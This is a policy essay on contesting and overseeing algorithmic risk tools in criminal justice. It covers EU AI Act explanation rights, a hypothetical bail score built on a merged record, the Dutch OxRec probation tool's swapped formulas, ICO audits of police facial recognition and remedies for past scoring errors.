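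Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask an agency to explain a decision it based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, including those used in criminal justice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their rights. The explanation should cover "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the ban on solely automated decisions, this right applies even if a human made the final decision. It does not expressly entitle the person to error rates, source code or a correction.

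EU or national law can restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. A suspect may also not know that police used a system, because the Act leaves police to follow the Law Enforcement Directive's rules on telling people about its use, and police systems are listed in a non-public section of the EU's register. Article 86 also depends on the Act's high-risk categories, so a defendant would be unwise to rely on it before the postponed rules for those categories apply.

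### A bail score with another woman's record

Suppose police arrest Leah Brandt for shoplifting. She has one old conviction, but a court database has merged her record with that of another Leah Brandt, who has a pending assault charge and has missed court twice. The county uses a risk tool, invented for this example, that adds one point for each earlier conviction, three for a pending charge and one for each missed court date. It recommends release for up to 2 points, supervision for 3 to 5, and cash bail for 6 or more.

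| | Points she received | Correct points |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Pending charge | 3 | 0 |
| Missed court dates | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 1 |
| Recommendation | Cash bail | Release |

Under formal review, the judge sees a score of 6 and has every power the rules require, including the power to override it. Brandt's lawyer receives the printout a few minutes before the hearing. Brandt says she has never missed court, but the judge has heard the same claim from people who had missed court, and the database seems to contradict her. The judge sets bail at $2,000, which Brandt can't pay.

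Three weeks later the prosecutor offers to let her go home that day if she pleads guilty, and she accepts. If police arrest her again, the new conviction will add a fourth legitimate-looking entry to her file, and her score will be 7. Even if someone later removes the other woman's entries, the conviction will remain, although she might never have pleaded guilty without those entries.

Real contestability would change what happens before and during the first hearing:

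| What she needs | Formal review | Real contestability |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The judge mentions the score | She and her lawyer learn of it before the hearing |
| Inputs | A total and a label | Each entry, its points and its case number |
| Method and error rates | Perhaps a general warning | The published points and local test results |
| Expert help | Only if she can pay | Public funding if the dispute is technical |
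| A response | The judge may listen | The judge must resolve the dispute and give reasons |
| Remedy | A later appeal, if she can wait in jail | A corrected score the same day |

Her lawyer looks up the assault case and finds a different date of birth. The judge moves the hearing to the afternoon, and a court employee compares the two women's fingerprint records, removes the other woman's entries and recalculates the score as 1. Removing only the missed court dates would have left it at 4, and removing only the pending charge would have left it at 3. The judge could still refuse to release her, but would have to give reasons that did not depend on the other woman's record.

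The county also has to correct the original database and tell any agency that copied the entries. Otherwise the police could load the wrong entries again at her next arrest. None of this requires access to source code, and the extra work is fairly small because staff already look up the records to calculate the score.

If the records were right but the tool overestimated women's risk, Brandt would have a harder case. She would need results from tests of the tool's accuracy for women and probably an expert, and the dispute could take months. In the meantime, the judge could disregard the score and decide bail on the charge, her record and her own account.

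## Monitoring, inspection and withdrawal after launch

When a judge corrects Leah Brandt's score, the correction fixes only her file. Judges see cases one at a time, so the judge probably won't learn whether the database merged other people's records too. Somebody has to compare many cases to see that a tool is going wrong, and they can do that only if staff have kept the records.

| What to record | What it lets a supervisor find out |
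|---|---|
| Each use, with the software version and threshold | Which cases a later fault affected |
| The full output, including rejected candidates | Whether the tool's results are shifting |
| The reviewer's view before and after seeing the output, with reasons | What the tool changed |
| What happened to the person later | How many errors the tool made and how many the reviewer caught |
| Complaints and corrections | Faults that the outcome data hide |

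Data protection limits how much data an agency can keep. The ICO, for example, wants police to keep data from face searches no longer than necessary. A force can delete the pictures and keep the scores and decisions, but then nobody can rerun the search.

### When an old validation stops being true

A validation study tests one version of a tool on the people and under the police practices of its time. Any of these can change without anyone updating the study.

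Changes in policing are easy to mistake for changes in behaviour. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people on probation commit an offence within two years, and the police arrest half of them. A tool that predicts rearrest correctly gives the group an average risk of 15 per cent. Then the police hire more officers and arrest 70 per cent of the offenders. Rearrests rise from 150 to 210, so the tool seems to underestimate risk. Recalibrating it would raise the average score by 40 per cent, even though the same number of people are offending. The agency has to find out why the rearrest rate changed before it adjusts the tool.

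Rearrest counts vary partly by chance. If a tool gives 400 people a 30 per cent risk of rearrest, the agency should expect about 120 rearrests. The standard deviation, a measure of random spread, is √(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 9. A count within two standard deviations, from 102 to 138, could easily be chance, but the agency should retest the tool if the count is 150. With only 40 people, the expected count is 12 and the range runs from about 6 to 18, so a small county could easily fail to notice that a tool's estimates are twice people's real risk.

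When a tool predicts two years ahead, staff must also wait more than two years after launch for the first full set of outcomes. But they can find many software faults on the first day by entering invented cases and comparing the results with answers worked out by hand. They should repeat this after every update. For example, a new version of face search software may score similarity on a different scale, so a threshold that was safe before may now be too low.

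An agency could agree on triggers like these before launch, when nobody yet depends on the tool:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| New software version or threshold | Run cases with known answers before going live |
| New groups of people or types of offence | Validate the tool on them first |
| Outcomes outside the expected range | Find the cause, then retest |
| Credible complaint of bias | Compare error rates between groups by a fixed date |
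| Confirmed fault that changes people's labels | Suspend the tool and list the affected cases |

### Seven years of wrong scores in Dutch probation

Dutch probation staff used a tool called OxRec for about seven years before anyone found that the software had swapped two of its formulas. OxRec, developed at Oxford University, uses facts such as age, sex and drug use to estimate someone's chance of reoffending within two years, and labels the risk low, medium or high. The three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018 and required staff to complete it for every report advising prosecutors or courts. In 2023 and 2024 they used it more than 43,500 times a year.

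The country's justice inspectorate discovered the fault in 2025, during its first investigation of algorithms. As the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (2026) explains in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), inspectors examined the program code and found three mistakes:

- The program used the formula for prisoners on people who had not been in prison, and the other way round.
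- It treated people detained for less than six months as if they had not been detained. For them, the two mistakes cancelled out.
- It gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 when predicting general reoffending, so those people's risk looked too low.

The organisations had also dropped two of the model's original questions, on migration background and serious mental illness. They removed migration background because the constitution forbids discrimination by ethnicity. But the program then gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migrant background, because that was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose data the developers had used. It also treated everyone as having no serious mental illness.

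To estimate the effect, the inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through the calculation, with and without the defects. The estimated chance of any reoffending was too low in 75 per cent of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. The label was wrong about 21 per cent of the time (14.4 per cent too low and 6.7 per cent too high). For violent reoffending, about 6 per cent of labels were wrong. The simulation did not use real case files, so the share of real people with a wrong label could be higher or lower.

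Even with correct code, the tool would have been poorly suited to the people it scored. Its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, but Dutch staff also used it on suspects who had not been convicted. The Dutch definitions of 11 of its 13 factors differed from the originals. For example, people in the Swedish data counted as employed if they had at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children. The tool's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in the Dutch validation. After finding that the tool overestimated risk in the Netherlands, the developers lowered everyone's score in the same way but did not recalculate the weights. The organisations did not validate it again after launch.

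#### Why staff did not catch it

The software showed staff a percentage and a label, but not the weights behind them, and prompted them for their final judgment immediately afterwards. Staff heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. The podcast also suggested that staff who disagreed with a low rating could check whether the score was one or two points from "medium" and adjust their judgment accordingly, although the average error was about five points.

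Staff agreed with OxRec in 78 per cent of cases, but the inspectorate could not establish how often they would have reached the same conclusion without the tool. Some of the five employees the inspectorate interviewed gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, and sometimes used it to decide doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify the whole assessment and could depart from the tool.

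In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister said the score reflected social and economic status. Five years later, the service had taken no steps to measure or reduce any discrimination. It had also argued that the score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average, an effect so small that keeping the score is hard to justify.

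No single person or committee was responsible for the tool, and knowledge about it was scattered across the three organisations. The probation service argued that OxRec was not AI, and so not covered by the EU AI Act, because it did not continuously learn. The inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the Act's requirements, including automatic logging, from August 2030. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* to explore where statistics ends and AI begins. The probation service needs logs and software tests either way, because swapping two formulas does the same harm in a statistical tool as in an AI system.

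### What auditors found in British policing

The ICO's August 2026 report on police facial recognition covered audits of five forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The regulator called for checks on accuracy and bias, among other things. It found higher compliance in live facial recognition than in after-the-event searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. This may be because cameras in a shopping street attract more public attention than a search at a detective's desk.

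These audits mainly examine how forces handle personal data. The ICO's first, of South Wales and Gwent in 2025, gave a "high level of assurance" about the forces' procedures but did not focus on the technology itself, according to Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. A force could therefore do well in such an audit while using biased software. Computer Weekly pointed out that the published summary gave the priority of each recommendation but no specifics. This made it hard for outsiders to check whether the forces had done what the ICO asked.

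In November 2026 the ICO's audit of London's Metropolitan Police produced 29 recommendations, including three urgent ones about after-the-event searches. The law requires an impact assessment when handling personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the force has one for these searches. The assessment describes how the force processes the data and why this serves the public, but an auditor still has to check what staff do in practice.

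Essex Police had already paused its live facial recognition cameras over possible accuracy and bias risks when the ICO began its audit. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial* covers later evaluations of the system and the ICO's advice that every force should routinely test for bias from the software's design, its training data or the people on the watchlist. Watchlist bias is easy to overlook because even perfectly accurate software will lead officers to stop more people from one group if the list contains more of them.

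### Who can stop a tool

Essex Police could switch off its own cameras, but outside inspectors often depend on the agency to act.

| Who acted | Power used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Police | Stopping its own tool | Live cameras paused before the audit |
| Dutch inspectorate | Recommendation | OxRec paused about seven months after the first warning |
| ICO audits of five forces | Recommendation | All 107 recommendations accepted at least in part |
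| ICO action against the Metropolitan Police | Binding notice | Order two years after the conduct ended |
| Dutch court in the SyRI case | Judgment | Welfare fraud tool struck down |

The Dutch inspectorate warned the probation organisations in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In its answers to a member of parliament, the government attributed the delay to the time staff needed to agree on new ways of working (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026).

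That explanation is partly convincing. The inspectorate thought it logical to suspend OxRec if nobody could fix it quickly, but it had not studied the effects of a suspension. The probation service had told the inspectors that a suspension would be very harmful to its operations. During the pause, staff used safeguards such as having a colleague check each assessment, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The inspectors found no coding errors in three other tools, used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and the service kept using them. It plans to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements.

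Still, a colleague could have checked the decisions in July too, at least in cases close to a threshold. An agency that depends on a tool will usually find reasons to keep it running a little longer. One solution is to let an outside body suspend a tool after a serious fault, with a short deadline for the agency to show that it has fixed the fault or that stopping would do more harm. The agency's knowledge of the work would still count, but the agency would find it harder to delay.

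The ICO can already issue orders, but it can be slow to use this power. In October 2026 it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over Auror, a platform where retailers share shoplifting reports and camera footage (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). The case did not concern facial recognition. Staff had used the platform from March 2023 to September 2024, although the force had never approved it (Heaton, 2026, *Free to use, never approved*). They created about 500 accounts and, during 2024, uploaded personal information about 179 people, three of them under 18. The accounts were free, so no purchase prompted a review. The ICO issued the notice two years after the use stopped.

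#### The British plan for a new regulator

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes a statute covering facial recognition and similar technologies. The statute would give the police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles, with powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards".

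How much the new body changes will depend on the powers the statute gives it. If it can suspend a tool, demand test results and inspect software as well as paperwork, it could prevent a repeat of the hidden bias in the national database search. If it can only publish findings, the police will still make the final decision on whether to keep using a tool.

Critics had set out their demands before the plan appeared. In February, Garbett's *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) called on the Metropolitan Police to stop using live facial recognition immediately, and called for a law that would allow it only for the most serious and urgent crimes and ban other uses by public authorities and private companies. In June, digital rights groups sent the government a list of the human rights protections they considered "minimum, necessary", according to Computer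 Weekly's *Civil society* (2026). SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch wanted the police to halt deployment until Parliament had legislated. The Metropolitan Police instead planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, after a six-month pilot in Croydon that led to 173 arrests.

The critics are right that a strong regulator is not enough. A regulator can enforce only the limits that Parliament sets, and if the law permits scanning for minor offences, even a strict one must accept it. The case for a complete halt is harder to judge, because the police would also lose arrests for serious crimes. But if the police expand scanning first, Parliament will find it harder to set narrow limits later.

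### Blame and the nearest human

When a tool contributes to a mistake, the person who signed the decision is the easiest to identify. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had little practice at flying by hand in those conditions, but many accounts of the crash focused on their errors.

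A probation officer using OxRec was in a similar position. The officer had to use the tool, could not see its weights and had learned to distrust unaided judgment, and the officer's name was on the report. Blaming the officer for the swapped formulas would be unfair. The Dutch government seems to have recognised this, since one reason it gave for the pause was that staff should not have to answer for the tool's use.

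A fairer approach is to hold each party responsible for what it could have known and changed. The vendor should answer for whether the product works as described and tell customers about known faults and the effects of each update. The agency should answer for choosing the tool, testing the installed version on its own population, setting the threshold and giving reviewers enough time. The reviewer should answer for the facts of the case and the reasons for the decision.

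In the OxRec case, the probation organisations bear most of the responsibility, because the coding mistakes were in their software and the correct formulas were public. The developers share some responsibility for how well the model fits Dutch cases, since they adjusted it for Dutch use without recalculating its weights.

This division does not excuse every reviewer. If the complaint in Robert Dillon's case is accurate, the investigator knew that Dillon lived hundreds of miles away and left that out of the warrant application. Bad software explains why Dillon became a suspect, but not that omission. An agency also shouldn't be able to transfer its responsibility to a vendor by contract. The vendor may owe the agency money, but the person the agency detained should not have to work out whether the agency or the vendor caused the error before getting a remedy.

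### What is owed for old errors

The Dutch government regretted the wrong labels but said it could not establish whether they had led to different advice, let alone different court decisions. It argued that probation advice always rests on human judgment, which nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

This argument is partly true. Courts also weigh the offence, the person's history and many other factors, and the inspectorate did not study how the scores affected sentences. But the human reviewer was supposed to protect people from the tool's mistakes, and under this argument the reviewer's involvement becomes a reason not to look for the people those mistakes harmed. If officers had recorded their own assessments before seeing the scores, the service could at least see which officers changed their minds.

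The service can still recalculate the scores wherever it has kept the answers. Much of this information probably exists, since the inspectorate thought the data collected since 2018 could have been used to retrain the model. If real cases resembled the simulation, about 2,900 of the 43,500 assessments a year would have received a label for general reoffending that was too high (43,500 × 0.067). The swapped formulas inflated the scores of people who had not been in prison, so a search for affected cases could start with them.

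People whose label was too high should be told what the error was and which decisions used the score. Cases where someone is still in custody or under restrictions are the most urgent. An officer who was not involved in the original advice could reassess them with the correct score, and a court could reconsider the decision if the advice changes. Where the sentence is over, the service can still correct the file so that the old label does not influence the next report.

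Compensation is more difficult because most people will be unable to prove that a lower score would have changed their sentence. Requiring that proof would reward the agency for keeping poor records. It would be fairer to presume that a wrong label affected the outcome if the report relied on it and the outcome was harsher than usual for similar cases, unless the agency could show otherwise. Some people would then receive money for an error that made no difference, which is a real drawback, but at present people who had no way to discover the error bear the whole loss.

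More of the simulated errors understated risk than overstated it. Courts should not reopen finished sentences to make them harsher, because the state made the mistake. Staff could still use a corrected score to offer someone on probation more support or to adjust their supervision.

Reviewing every case since 2018 would take officers away from current work, and many reviews would change nothing. The service could begin with the cases in the 97 published court rulings that the inspectorate found mentioning an OxRec estimate. All of those estimates were for general reoffending, where the errors were largest. The published versions omit people's names, but the courts have them.
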